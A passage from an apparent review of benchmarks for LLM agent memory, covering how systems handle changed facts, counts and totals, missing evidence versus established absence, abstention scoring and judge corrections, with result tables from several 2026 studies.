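*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for both mistakes. In its main example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so the agent plans a review for 3 p.m. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, so the review is no longer possible. If the user had also agreed to join by phone from the airport, the review could still go ahead, because a second reason supports it.

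The StateGraph system asks a model, for each possible link between two facts, whether the second would still hold if the first no longer did and everything else stayed the same. It discards the second fact only if the answer is no and no independent support has appeared since. If the answer is unclear, it marks the second fact as uncertain. Truth maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s, also withdrew beliefs that had lost their support, but they received the dependencies as input, whereas StateGraph has to find them in conversation.

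The team's benchmark, StateChangeBench, has 50 cases. The scores below are F1 over the facts that a system should have discarded because of a change elsewhere. The last column shows the share of facts that the system discarded wrongly.

| System | One step away | Two steps | Three or more | Wrongly discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1% | 47.2% | 30.8% | 17.2% |
| Whole history in context | 72.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% | 12.1% |
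| CUPMem | 75.8% | 62.9% | 49.1% | 10.6% |
| StateGraph | 82.7% | 79.3% | 75.1% | 5.2% |

When StateGraph instead marked every fact it reached as outdated, the share of wrongly discarded facts rose from 5.2% to 25.0%. Similar wording can also cause this mistake. In an example from *PACMI* (2026), a hotel sells out, and the memory also contains a similar record that the news doesn't affect. A system that removes whatever resembles the outdated record would delete that one too.

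Wang and colleagues wrote the 50 cases themselves, with only 10 to 15 at each distance, and did not record how many times they ran each system. On STALE, which another team wrote, StateGraph scored 52.0% and their version of CUPMem 51.7%. StateGraph's large lead on its own benchmark may therefore not carry over to other tests.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) provides some independent support for the decline with distance. In its test, an agent uses stored verdicts about software packages to decide whether to publish them. Every verdict was accurate when recorded, but some packages later became unsafe because something they depended on had failed. With an ordinary fact memory, the agent published 55% of the unsafe packages one step from the failure and 71% of those three or more steps away. The proposed system, Tether, follows the dependencies and presents affected verdicts as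 unsettled, so the agent checks those packages before publishing them.

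## Testing counts, totals and complete lists

Questions about counts, totals and complete lists test whether a memory system can supply every relevant record, not just the best match. If the system misses a single payment, for example, the total paid will be wrong.

### How retrieval limits a count

The full version of the question about Vera's business trips has a minimal supporting set of 44 records, and Gao and colleagues let each system return 15 items per question. If every item holds one record, the answer model receives at most

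15 / 44 ≈ 34%

of the records it needs, however well the system ranks them. A system can get round this limit only by returning more items, or by storing items that cover several records, such as whole conversations or a running total that it keeps up to date.

Few MemDerive questions need as many as 44 records, but accuracy fell well before that point. The four memory systems correctly answered 73.19% to 93.48% of the questions that needed a single record, but only 14.77% to 26.85% of those that needed ten or more.

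Accuracy also fell as derivations got wider, where width is the largest number of nodes at any one level of the derivation graph. On questions that need few successive steps, Mem0's accuracy fell from 83.05% for the narrowest derivations to 21.97% for the widest. On derivations that were both wide and deep, the memory systems scored 15.25% to 25.22%, while the answer model scored 86.80% when given only the supporting records. Most of the loss therefore came from what the memory systems supplied, not from the answer model's mistakes in combining it.

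The limit on items seems to explain much of this. Mem0 answered 48.30% of all MemDerive questions correctly with 15 items. On a sample of 400 questions, Gao and colleagues limited the amount of text instead of the number of items, and Mem0 reached 77.25% with 8,000 tokens. The sample was no easier than the full set, since the answer model scored about 80% on both when it had the whole history. Mem0 had evidently stored much of the necessary information but returned too little of it under the item limit.

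### Duplicates, corrections, categories and dates

A system can also find every relevant record and still get the total wrong. Suppose a manager asks how much the company spent on client dinners in May, and the history contains these records:

- **12 March:** Tessa Kuhn becomes a client.
- **3 May:** Dinner with Omar Said, a client, for €120.
- **9 May:** Dinner with Tessa Kuhn for €80.
- **10 May:** The card statement shows €80 at the restaurant where Tessa ate.
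- **16 May:** The bill for 3 May was €102, not €120.
- **2 June:** Receipt for a dinner with Omar on 30 May, for €60.

The correct total is 102 + 80 + 60 = €242, assuming that no dinner went unrecorded. Each of these mistakes gives a different one:

| Mistake | Total |
|---|---|
| Counting the card statement as another dinner | €322 |
| Using the uncorrected bill | €260 |
| Counting both the old bill and the corrected one | €362 |
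| Missing that Tessa is a client | €162 |
| Going by the date of the receipt | €182 |

Removing duplicates is risky too, because two similar records may describe different events. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) describes a duplicate and a mistaken merge in one agent's notes on a group's expenses. The agent recorded a single €18 round twice, as "drinks" and as "beers at the pub". It also merged two museum bills, €45 paid by Alice and €48 paid by Bob, into one €48 bill paid by Alice.

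### Scoring counts and lists

Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right. For a list, a tester can instead compute F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that are listed).

Petrov and colleagues give the example of a system asked which companies are active. The correct answer is Globex and Initech, but the system answers Globex and Initrode. Globex is correct, Initrode is a false positive and Initech is a false negative, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2, and exact match is 0. If the question had been how many companies are active, the same system would have answered "two" and received full marks.

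Precision and recall also show whether a system tends to add false facts or miss true ones. On the aggregation questions in this test, Zep gave 11 false facts and missed 7 true ones, while xmemory gave no false facts but missed 5.

Partial credit is reasonable when each item on a list is useful by itself, as in a list of restaurants to try. It is misleading when someone needs the complete list, for example to warn every customer who bought a faulty product, or when the list is used to calculate a total.

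It can also hide failures when a tester pools the members of all lists before computing F1, as Petrov and colleagues do. Suppose a system names 18 of the 20 members of one long list and no false ones, then gives one wrong name for each of two lists with a single member. It has 18 true positives, 2 false positives and 4 false negatives, so

F1 = (2 × 18) / (2 × 18 + 2 + 4) ≈ 86%,

although it answered none of the three questions completely.

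A count has no individual items to score, so a tester has to compare the number itself with the correct answer. Software does this more reliably than an LLM judge. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) graded 3,870 answers with both methods and read the 47 for which the two grades differed. In 36 of these, the LLM judge had accepted a wrong answer, typically a count that was one or two too low.

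Even an exactly correct count can rest on the wrong records. Let S be the set of events that a system counts and S* the set it should count. The error in the count is

|S| − |S\*| = |S \ S\*| − |S\* \ S|,

which is the number of extra events minus the number of missed ones. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the question is how many times an agent successfully opened something. The correct steps are 1, 4 and 6. A system that counts steps 1, 3 and 4 includes a failed attempt and misses a success, but still answers three.

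Gao and colleagues guard against such coincidences with a second score. It counts an answer as correct only if at least half of the records the system cites belong to the support and those citations cover at least half of a minimal supporting set.

### Combining facts from many sessions

The Aggregation task in *MEME* tests a mild version of the problem, because each answer combines only a few facts, which the user mentioned in separate sessions and never changed. The six memory systems averaged 23%. The Markdown file scored 45%, Mem0 35%, embedding retrieval 33%, Karpathy Wiki 18%, BM25 5% and Graphiti 1%. BM25 scored 100% on exact recall of single facts, so a perfect score on lookups does not show that a system can combine several facts.

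Part of the difficulty came from the answer model, since GPT-4.1 mini scored only 27% even with the whole conversation in context. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the answer model, the Markdown file scored 65% on a subset of 20 episodes, and 80% when Claude Opus 4.7 also maintained the file.

*MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses histories in which facts change much more often, with 86 updates on average. One of its counting questions is how many different people an article has ever listed as an album's producer. A memory that overwrites old values can't answer this question.

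The systems averaged 47.5% on questions about the latest value and 27.3% on counting questions. The table shows the counting scores with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the answer model. bAbI consists of very short stories about people and objects, while HorizonBench consists of long dialogues about a user's preferences.

| System | bAbI | Wikipedia revisions | Code commits | HorizonBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
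| Whole history in context | 40.5% | 22.2% | 21.1% | 0.8% |
| Embedding retrieval | 80.0% | 15.9% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| HippoRAG | 80.0% | 19.1% | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| AtomMem | 43.8% | 14.3% | 24.7% | 2.9% |
| Mem-α | 70.4% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| MemAgent | 24.3% | 36.5% | 51.6% | 1.8% |

MemAgent did best on Wikipedia revisions and code commits, probably because it builds its memory for one question. It can pick out what to count as it reads, but it has to reread the history for every new question. The other memory systems build one memory before they receive any question. The low scores for the whole history are partly due to the model's limit of 65,000 tokens, since the Wikipedia histories average 195,000. The limit can't explain the 40.5% on bAbI, where the average story has about 300 tokens.

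Lee and colleagues also tested SimpleMem, a system that compresses a conversation and removes repetition. This works when people repeat themselves, but successive versions of an article are nearly identical, and the questions are about the small differences between them. SimpleMem reduced about 184,000 characters of revisions to between five and ten entries, which discarded most of the history.

These scores require an exact match. When an LLM judge instead gave partial credit on a five-level scale, the counting average rose from 27.3% to 35.6%, which is still low.

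### Shared bills

Petrov and colleagues tested totals using messages about a series of lunches, in an experiment named after the bill-sharing app Splitwise. Each message describes one lunch in ordinary language, including the date, restaurant, who came, the amount and who paid. The questions range from who attended a lunch to how much one person owes another.

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| xmemory | 95.2% |
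| Consumer applications from leading AI companies | about 92% |
| Supermemory | 73.75% |
| Cognee | 68.0% |
| Mem0 with graph | 59.1% |
| Mem0 without graph | 54.9% |
| Markdown file with balances only | 40% |
| Zep | 25.7% |
| Markdown file with every transaction | 12% |

Petrov and colleagues caution that the test suits xmemory, their own product. They generated the messages from a known event model, in which every lunch has the same fields, so a system with a matching schema has a clear advantage. They don't present the result as a measure of open-ended conversational memory.

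The consumer applications came within about three points of xmemory, which suggests that a dedicated schema isn't the only way to do well. However, Petrov and colleagues could test these applications only as an ordinary user would, not as components for developers. The file with every transaction scored 12%, which shows that keeping all the records isn't enough if the agent can't add them up reliably.

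StructMemEval, a benchmark by Shutova and colleagues, includes a harder version. The agent reads at least 250 messages, some of them irrelevant, and then has to cancel debts that run in a circle and settle the rest. If Ana owes Ben €10, Ben owes Cem €10 and Cem owes Ana €10, nobody has to pay anything. An agent that misses the third debt will conclude that Ana owes Cem €10.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, plain retrieval, Mem0 and the retrieval system EMem answered none of these questions correctly. Mem-agent, which keeps notes in Markdown files, answered 16% correctly, although it scored 98% on family trees and company hierarchies. In single runs of Mem-agent with other models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 7%. The main benchmark has only 15 such scenarios, so small differences between models mean little.

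The main cause was errors in recording transactions, not poor arithmetic. The agent handled most messages correctly, but occasionally skipped a transaction, recorded one twice or invented one, such as a €15 sandwich. Even an agent that processes each message correctly 99% of the time has only about an 8% chance (0.99²⁵⁰) of getting through 250 messages without an error, assuming errors are independent. Instructions on how to organise a ledger raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored zero with them.

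### Letting a program do the counting

Language models also miscount records that are in their context. In one example from Yang and colleagues, an agent takes 150 steps in a simulated home, and a model must count how often the agent performed each type of action. With the whole log in context, Qwen3-32B reported 70 "go" actions instead of 77 and gave wrong counts for five of the eight action types.

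A model can become less accurate at counting as the number of events grows, even when it can see them all. Yang and colleagues asked for the same count at three points in each of 20 such logs. Qwen3-32B was right in all 20 logs when there were 14 events to count on average, in 17 when the average was 27, and in 16 when it was 53. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-8B declined less.

Their system, TallyMem, leaves the counting to a program. It works in three steps:

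1. Before any question arrives, TallyMem turns the log into a ledger with one row per step, which lists the tool, action, target, outcome and any changes.
2. When a question arrives, a language model writes a specification with a range of steps, the conditions an event must meet, and an operation such as counting, listing or grouping.
3. A program applies the specification to every row and gives the answer model the result, with the numbers of the steps it counted.

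The answer model also receives passages from the original log. Yang and colleagues measured what the program adds by comparing TallyMem with a system that supplies these passages but no ledger.

| Test with Qwen3-32B | Passages only | TallyMem |
|---|---|---|
| 645 generated questions about counts, lists and first or last events | 82.8% | 93.8% |
| 776 MINTEval questions about code commits | 35.2% | 49.0% |
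| 2,496 questions from AMA-Bench, a test on agents' action logs | 69.8% | 71.1% |

The gain on AMA-Bench is small because most of its questions don't combine many events. Among 37 questions that combine more than 100 events, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 48.6%. The MINTEval gain came mainly from questions about the order of changes and about earlier values. On counting questions alone, TallyMem scored 47.5%, compared with 31.1% for passages only. The model given as much of the history as fit in its context scored 52.5%, which is not statistically significantly different from TallyMem's score.

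The program executed every specification correctly, so the remaining errors had other causes. Yang and colleagues examined 148 wrong answers to AMA-Bench questions and set aside 44 that were unclear or due to faulty references or grading. Of the other 104, 51 came from a specification that didn't match the question. In one, a search for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10". On the generated questions, the model often counted views of a file as modifications, even though the question named the commands that qualified as modifications.

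These mistakes are easier to find than a miscount, because the specification and the step numbers show what the program counted. But in 26 of the 51 cases, the specification was a defensible reading of an ambiguous question. For example, when asked which objects an agent had interacted with, the program counted visits to furniture, while the reference answer included only objects the agent had picked up or moved. A fair counting question therefore has to define what counts as an event.

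The program also can't count anything the ledger doesn't record. TallyMem scored only 30.6% when asked how many commands had ended with a non-zero exit code, which usually signals an error, because the ledger had no field for exit codes. The closest field recorded whether a step had failed, but a search that finds nothing can return a non-zero code without having failed. Specifications that the researchers wrote by hand did no better.

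## Telling "there is none" from "the evidence is missing"

A teacher planning a class trip asks the school's agent whether a pupil, Nadia, has any food allergies. An agent that found nothing may reply "No" or "I don't know", and the teacher will pack a different lunch depending on the reply. The school's records could contain any of the following.

| Case | What the history contains | Correct reply |
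|---|---|---|
| Established absence | Nadia's medical form, with "none" under food allergies | No |
| Never mentioned | Messages about Nadia, but nothing about allergies | Unknown |
| Stated as open | A message from her father that an allergy test is under way | Unknown until the result arrives |
| Lapsed | The form with "none", then a nurse's note that Nadia reacted to a snack and needs a new assessment | Unknown, although it used to be no |
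| Not retrieved | A form listing hazelnuts, which the search didn't return | Yes, hazelnuts |

If nobody has mentioned allergies, the allergy test is still under way, or the form has lapsed, the evidence is missing, so a benchmark can accept "unknown" as the answer. A good assistant would still add the reason, because the teacher needs it to decide whether to ring the parents, wait for the test or speak to the nurse. Petrov and colleagues likewise want a memory to distinguish between values that people explicitly left open, explicitly rejected, or never mentioned.

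If the form lists hazelnuts, "unknown" is simply wrong. The school has the answer and its agent failed to find it.

### Why a failed search looks like silence

The answer model sees only the question and the retrieved text. Suppose the search returns the same ten messages whether or not the hazelnut form exists. In symbols, let H₁ be the history without the form, H₂ the history with it, and R the retrieval step. Then

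R(q, H₁) = R(q, H₂) = C,

and the answer model has to reply to question q from C in both cases. Any reply it gives is equally likely under H₁ and H₂. "Unknown" is the sensible reply to C, but it is correct for H₁ and a false refusal for H₂. Better instructions to the answer model can't fix this, because they don't add the missing information.

The memory system could help by reporting what it searched and what it found. A report that it had checked Nadia's form and found the allergy field empty would give the answer model more information than ten unrelated messages do. A ranked search can't produce such a report, because it returns its ten best matches however poor they are. Petrov and colleagues add that a system needs strong evidence that no later statement contradicts the absence, which requires checking everything relevant in the store.

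A store with a schema makes that check easier, but an empty field is still ambiguous. An empty allergy field could mean that nobody mentioned an allergy, or that the system missed the mention when it wrote the record. A tester therefore has to judge the memory system against the full history, and the answer model against the text it received.

### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978), Raymond Reiter distinguished two ways to interpret the absence of a fact from a database. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact that the database doesn't contain or imply is false. People read flight timetables this way. If a timetable lists no flight from Oslo to Malta, they conclude that there is none. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact may be true or false.

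Conversations are mostly open-world, because people don't tell an assistant everything. An agent that says Nadia has no allergies because it found no mention of any is wrongly treating the messages as a complete record. But an agent that always assumed its records might be incomplete could never answer "none" or give a total.

SQL, the standard database query language, marks missing values with NULL, which can mean that there is no value or that the value exists but nobody knows it. Comparing a value with NULL gives "unknown" rather than true or false. Sums, however, skip NULLs. If three dinners are recorded as €80, €60 and NULL, SQL's sum is €140, with no warning that an amount is missing. A memory system that stores unknown amounts as empty fields can make the same mistake.

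Completeness statements let a database be closed in some places and open in others. Alon Levy studied them in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (1996). For example, a company that has recorded every trip from 2026 but only some from 2025 can count its 2026 trips reliably, even though its database is incomplete. An answer is complete if adding records that the completeness statements still allow could not change it.

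This test also shows which questions need a completeness statement. One booking is enough to establish that an employee has planned a trip to Drossel, and further bookings can't change that. But another booking could change the number of trips, their total cost, or the answer "no, never".

### Vera's trips before June

In the earlier example of Vera's business trips, the records show three foreign trips by the end of May, but Gao and colleagues label the total "unknown" until the June record rules out a fourth.

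That record shows that one list is complete, but it doesn't show, for instance, that Vera has no other hotel bookings. The record's date also matters, because a trip added in October would make the list outdated.

A helpful assistant asked in May might reply "at least three so far, but I can't tell whether that's all of them". The benchmark checks only for the label "unknown", so it gives no credit for the lower bound. In the shortened history, however, the June record is also the first to link the trips to Vera, so a strict reader in May couldn't attribute even those three to her.

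### Scoring each kind of answer separately

Gao and colleagues give every MemDerive question one of three labels. A question is "answerable" if the history determines an ordinary answer, "justified-zero" if the history shows that the answer is zero or empty, and "unknown" if the history doesn't determine the answer.

| Label | Questions | Share | Score for a system that always gives this kind of reply |
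|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,176 | 78.2% | 78.2% on labels alone |
| Justified-zero | 137 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unknown | 190 | 12.6% | 12.6% |

A system that always replied "unknown" would therefore answer 190 of the 1,503 questions (about 12.6%) correctly without storing anything. This score depends on the mix of questions. It would be 18.4% on MemDerive's shopping questions but 6.0% on its degree-planning questions.

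The benchmark also scores the labels alone, as "answerability accuracy". The systems ranked in the same order on this measure as on answer accuracy, with all four memory systems behind BM25. But a system that labelled every question "answerable" would score 78.2% without ever recognising missing evidence.

Neither overall score shows whether a system confuses "none" with "unknown". A system that replied "unknown" to every justified-zero question would lose only 9.1 points. A tester should therefore report the share of correct replies for each label. The tester should also count the two kinds of confusion separately, because telling the teacher "no allergies" when nobody knows is far more dangerous than telling her "unknown" when the form records "none".

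To get a justified-zero question right for the right reason, a system needs the completeness statement. Gao and colleagues asked for these statements directly, and most systems could supply them:

| System | Questions about completeness statements answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Mem0 | 99% |
| Cognee | 95% |
| Embedding retrieval | 93% |
| BM25 | 87% |
| MemoryOS | 75% |
| LightMem | 61% |

Most systems had therefore kept this information. They may still fail to retrieve it when asked for a count, because a question about how many trips go abroad has little in common with a sentence that says a list is complete.

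### When an old answer lapses

The Absence task in *MEME* tests the lapsed case. In the earlier example, where the user moves house without describing a new commute, the expected answer to "How do I get to work?" is "uncertain".

The six memory systems averaged 2%, and none scored above 6%. The answer models also struggled without a memory system.

| Answer model | Whole history | Only the necessary facts |
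|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not tested | 80% |

Part of the problem may be that "uncertain" isn't always the only reasonable reply. People normally assume that a fact still holds until they hear otherwise. For example, someone who cycled to work before moving may well still cycle. The benchmark rules out this assumption by having the user state the dependency explicitly. On a sample of 20 episodes, the team removed the wording that pointed to a future change and left only the current dependency. Scores with the necessary facts provided then fell from 37% to 4% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 64% to 20% for Sonnet 4.6. Readers could reasonably disagree about the answers to many of those questions.

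The ranking of the models also suggests that Absence measures more than the ability to follow dependencies. When given the necessary facts, Opus 4.7 beat Sonnet 4 by 93% to 60% on Cascade questions, where a stated rule gives the new value, but scored lower than Sonnet 4 on Absence. The models may differ in how readily they give up an old value when they have no new one.

The standard prompt also asks the answer model for only the value, which leaves no room for an answer like "you used to cycle, but that may have changed since you moved". The step-by-step prompt from the Cascade experiments, which allows reasoning, raised Absence scores from 0% to 42% for embedding retrieval and from 0% to 38% for Mem0. That prompt also explains how to solve the task, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the change in format.

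None of this fully explains the memory systems' score of 2%, which is far below even GPT-4.1 mini's 37%. Retrieving more text helped a little. On 40 episodes, with Sonnet 4 as the answer model, BM25's score rose from 8% with five items to 22% with twenty.

The task also shows how easily forgetting can look like caution. As in the Deletion task, *MEME* also requires a correct answer from before the change. Without this rule, the scores would have been misleading:

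| Filler in the history | Embedding retrieval's Absence score without the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| 32,000 tokens | 39% |
| 128,000 tokens | 63% |

As the filler grew, the search returned less relevant text, so the answer model output "I don't know" more often, which happened to match "uncertain". With the rule, the score stayed between 10% and 14%.

The rule doesn't catch a system that answers correctly only because it lost the relevant information. When GPT-5 maintained the Markdown file described earlier, it scored 28% on Absence. In one episode, it responded to news of a move by replacing a file of 32 entries with four new ones. This deleted the old commute along with everything else, so the agent later said it didn't have that information and got the question right. A tester could detect this by also asking about facts that the move shouldn't affect.

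Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60% with the same kind of file, for a better reason: it flagged the lapsed facts for the user to confirm.

### Unmentioned facts and false premises

*MemTrace* compares two situations in which a system shouldn't simply answer the question. A boundary probe is a question about something the user never mentioned, which the system should decline to answer. A conflict probe is a question with a premise that contradicts the history, which the system should correct. For example, if a user has said they work as a nurse, a conflict probe might refer to their job as a teacher. *MemTrace* adapts 100 facts of each kind from HaluMem and tests systems on them at several points in the histories of 20 users.

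| System | Unmentioned fact: correct | False premise: corrected | False premise: declined to answer | False premise: invented an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, reading the history | 89.6% | 88.6% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| HippoRAG | 94.4% | 80.2% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| BM25 | 96.6% | 76.7% | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| SimpleMem | 91.6% | 74.0% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| MIRIX | 97.1% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 18.1% |
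| A-Mem | 97.4% | 20.1% | 78.3% | 1.1% |
| Mem0 | 99.3% | 14.6% | 82.5% | 2.7% |

The last three columns overlap slightly, so some rows add up to more than 100%.

Mem0 did best on unmentioned facts and worst on false premises, while Qwen did the opposite. A system that declined every question would score 100% on the boundary probes, so a high score there isn't very informative by itself. LongMemEval's abstention questions, such as the one about a dog the user never mentioned, have the same limitation.

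*MemTrace* attributes Mem0's refusals to a failure to use evidence that was present. But it checked whether the evidence could be retrieved with a separate embedding search, which doesn't show what Mem0 itself returned. If Mem0 never returned the contradicting fact, declining was a sensible reply to the text the answer model received. With BM25 retrieval, the same answer model, GPT-4o mini, corrected 76.7% of the false premises, so it can make such corrections when it receives suitable text.

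### Correct answers without enough evidence

An answer can also match the reference even when the retrieved text doesn't support it. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using artificial logs from devices that switch between channels.

Suppose the visible part of a log shows that a device switched to channel A at time 10, and the question is which channel it was on at time 20. If the log may continue, a hidden entry could have switched it to channel B. Software proves that the visible text is insufficient by building a log with such an entry, cutting it to the same length, and confirming that the visible text is identical but the answer differs. This is the same as the database test, which checks whether an allowed addition could change the answer.

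A partial log can still be enough to answer a question. The entries are in chronological order, so a visible entry from time 21 shows that nothing up to time 20 is missing. If the question is which channel the device switched to first, later entries don't matter. A model therefore can't succeed by abstaining whenever the log is incomplete.

Xue and colleagues asked four questions about each of 80 logs and showed the models only the first 768 tokens. They told the models to answer only if the visible text and the rules determined the answer. Of the 320 questions, 104 had enough evidence and 203 did not. The software couldn't classify the other 13.

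| | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient evidence (104 questions)** | | |
| Correct answer | 83 | 77 |
| Abstained | 4 | 23 |
| **Insufficient evidence (203 questions)** | | |
| Abstained | 7 | 21 |
| Gave an answer that matched the reference | 87 | 85 |
| Gave an answer that didn't match | 109 | 97 |

Neither model abstained more often when the evidence was insufficient. Qwen abstained on 3.8% of the questions with sufficient evidence and 3.4% of those without it, while DeepSeek's rates were 22% and 10%.

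With only part of the log, Qwen matched 181 of the 320 references, but 87 of those answers had insufficient support, which ordinary scoring would not show. With the full log, it matched fewer references, 166. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the one decisive detail in each of 160 questions with "WITHHELD". Qwen abstained once and matched the hidden answer 72 times.

A single score for appropriate behaviour, which counts correct answers when the evidence suffices and abstentions when it doesn't, would also be misleading. Qwen behaved appropriately on 90 of the 307 classified questions and DeepSeek on 98. A program that abstained on every incomplete log would score 203 but fail every question with sufficient evidence.

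Both models ran without reasoning and could write at most 64 tokens, so models that reason first may do much better. The logs are also artificial and have few possible answers, so lucky matches are common. The experiment shows that an answer can match the reference without having support, but not how often this happens in real memory systems.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary accuracy scoring encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0 points. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer then earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points.

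If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t).

Answering has a positive expected score only if p, the confidence in the answer, is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Without a penalty, t is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

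Applying this rule to the 307 classified questions in the device-log experiment changes which model comes out ahead.

| | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference | 170 | 162 | 0 |
| Didn't match | 126 | 101 | 0 |
| Abstained | 11 | 44 | 307 |
| Score without a penalty | 170 | 162 | 0 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | 44 | 61 | 0 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −208 | −141 | 0 |

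Qwen leads without a penalty, but DeepSeek leads at t = 0.5 because it made fewer mistakes. At t = 0.75, both score worse than if they had declined to answer every question. These scores are only an illustration, since nobody told the models about a penalty and they might have behaved differently if told.

The rule needs a change for memory tests, where "unknown" is sometimes the correct answer. Under the original rule, an agent earns 0 for abstaining whether the history leaves the question open or contains the answer. Suppose a benchmark instead gives 1 point for "unknown" when it is correct. Let u be the probability that the history doesn't settle the question. Abstaining then has an expected score of u, so answering pays only if

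(p − t) / (1 − t) > u, or p > t + u(1 − t).

With t = 0.5 and u = 0.2, the threshold rises from 50% to 60%. MemDerive gives a point for a correct "unknown" but has no penalty for wrong answers, so t is 0 and the condition becomes p > u. Guessing then gives a higher expected score than answering "unknown" whenever the guess is more likely to be right than the question is to be unanswerable.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 70% chance of being right may be enough to recommend a restaurant, but not to tell a teacher that a child has no allergies.

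### False refusals and a judge that needed correcting

A penalty for wrong answers also encourages refusing, so a benchmark has to measure false refusals too. For example, DeepSeek abstained on the 23 questions even though the visible log determined the answer. Abstention questions alone can't reveal false refusals, because refusing is correct on every one.

A memory that has lost information may have an advantage on questions that call for abstention. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems with three forms of raw retrieval on LongMemEval-S and BEAM, the benchmark from *Beyond a Million Tokens*. Raw retrieval did better overall, but the best memory system scored higher on abstention, with 76.7% against 70.0% on LongMemEval-S and 76.2% against 61.2% on BEAM.

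HyperMem had the best abstention score on BEAM. But when the researchers gave the answer model all the stored memories that came from the relevant parts of the conversation, HyperMem had the lowest overall score of the six, at 55.0%. Its memory had apparently lost much of the information that other questions needed. This suggests, but does not prove, that HyperMem did well on abstention partly because it gave the answer model less text that could mislead it.

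The lead is also small. LongMemEval-S has only 30 abstention questions and BEAM has 40, so 6.7 points on LongMemEval-S is two questions. The comparison also takes the best of six memory systems but of only three forms of raw retrieval, which gives the memory systems more chances of a high score.

Every method scored 100% on abstention when the researchers supplied only the evidence for each question. An abstention question has no evidence, so the answer model received an empty context, with no passages from which to produce a wrong answer. Refusing is harder when the search returns ten passages on a related subject.

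The grading can also penalise a correct refusal. BEAM's judge gives zero to any reply that doesn't address the question, but Zhou and colleagues found that the released code left the question out of the judge's prompt, although the published prompt included it. They also found that the instructions didn't make clear whether "the conversation doesn't mention this", the correct reply to an abstention question, counts as addressing it.

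The team restored the question and told the judge that explicitly saying that information is missing counts as addressing the question. To avoid rewarding refusals everywhere, they added that such a reply earns credit only if the grading criterion concerns the missing information. They used the corrected prompt for all the systems, so their comparison is consistent, but their BEAM scores aren't directly comparable with scores from the original judge.

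### Checking and asking

An agent that recognises missing evidence can often do more than say "unknown". Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, tested whether models choose a suitable next step. Each item gives the model a piece of information from an earlier conversation and a later situation in which it might matter. The model chooses one of four actions:

- **Persist:** save the information permanently, such as a stated preference for dark mode.
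- **Use once:** apply it only in its original context, such as a request for APA citations in one report.
- **Verify:** check an outside source, for example before relying on last month's opening hours.
- **Clarify:** ask the user, for example when "make it like last time" could refer to several documents.

An agent can respond to missing evidence by verifying or clarifying, depending on who can supply the evidence. It can check a restaurant's opening hours on the restaurant's website, but only the user can say which document they meant.

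The test has 70 items, of which 18 require verifying and 12 require clarifying. Two people who hadn't written the items labelled them independently and agreed on 94.3% of them, and a third person settled the disagreements. Li and colleagues tested four models with three prompts each. In all 12 combinations, the model recognised a larger share of the verifying cases than of the clarifying cases. When the prompt gave only the definitions of the actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 89% of the verifying cases and 50% of the clarifying cases, while Qwen3.5-9B identified 67% and 0%.

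With so few items, only three of the 12 differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and none of the three involved a Claude model. The cases that required clarifying may also simply have been harder.

A clearer set of five rules for choosing an action raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 62.9% to 85.7%. Qwen improved less, from 55.7% to 62.9%, and chose to ask the user in only one of the 12 cases that required it.

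High scores on this test should be interpreted cautiously because a scenario's category often predicts the correct action. A lookup table that gave the most common correct action for each category would score 80.0%, and Sonnet scored 81.4% with the basic prompt. The models didn't see the categories, but they could have learned to recognise the same patterns.

The models also chose differently when they had to call a tool instead of naming an action. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 52.9%, and Gemma4-E4B's from 62.9% to 15.7%. Gemma called the tool for saving a memory on 41 of the 70 items and never called the one for asking the user. The prompts differed in wording as well as format, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, a model's stated choice may not predict what it does as an agent.

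Li and colleagues also built 36 items from real user messages. Only two required clarifying, and the local models they tested got both wrong under every prompt.

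## Finding the stage at which an answer went wrong

A hotel guest asks for a quiet room, but on her next visit the hotel's agent books her one above the bar. The memory system may never have saved her request. It may have saved the request but failed to find it when the agent made the booking. Or it may have found the request, but the answer model failed to use it. The booking looks the same in all three cases, but the first requires better extraction, the second better search, and the third a better answer model.

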